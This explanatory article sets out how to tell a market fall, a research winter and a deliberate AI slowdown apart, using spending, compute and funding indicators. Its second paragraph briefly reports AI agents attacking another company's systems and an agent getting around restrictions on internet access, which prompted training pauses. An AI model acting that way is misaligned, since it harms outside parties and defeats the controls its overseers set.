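
A market fall, a research winter and a deliberate slowdown can all delay AGI. In a market fall, share prices drop, but research may continue with money already raised. In a winter, research loses its funding too. In a deliberate slowdown, a developer has the money and chips to go faster but decides not to.

AI companies deliberately slowed some of their training in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for its products for two weeks, after its agents attacked another company's systems. In September it paused most other training of its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, and said it would resume once it had better safeguards. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On the day Anthropic went public, its CEO, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training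 and deployment of AI systems", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In his September essay he had suggested that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would help.

A company that runs short of money could describe a delay as caution, so its stated reason isn't enough to tell a slowdown from a winter. Its chip orders are better evidence, because a developer that pauses for safety has little reason to cancel chips it expects to use later, while one that can't raise money has to cancel them.

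Reasonable warning signs of a winter, with the latest readings, would be these:

| Measure | What would suggest a winter | Latest reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital spending by the four large companies | A fall lasting two years | Up 83% in a year |
| AI computing power added each quarter | A sustained fall | Growing about 2.5-fold a year |
| Funding for AI companies | Less than half the previous year's total | $496 billion in nine months, but lower each quarter |
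| Revenue of the leading developers | A fall lasting a year | Rising quickly |

According to Minevich's figures, funding fell from $239.1 billion in the first quarter to $103.3 billion in the third, before the worst of the market fall. A few very large deals can distort any one quarter, so the full-year figures for 2027 will be more informative.

Researchers' behaviour would change more slowly, but a change in it would be harder to dismiss. In the one clear winter, by Dongcha Beating's count, attendance at the main American AI conference fell 74%, from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. No measure taken two months after a market peak could show a similar decline.

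Capital spending also reacts late, since companies order chips and start buildings long before they finish paying for them. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large data-centre companies to announce a cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Between May and July, before the sell-off, PYMNTS questioned 180 technology executives at large American companies, and none of them planned to cut their AI budgets. Alphabet has said that its spending will rise "significantly" in 2027, and SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion. If companies like these lowered their plans for 2027 and then again for 2028, that would be much stronger evidence of a winter than share prices have provided so far.
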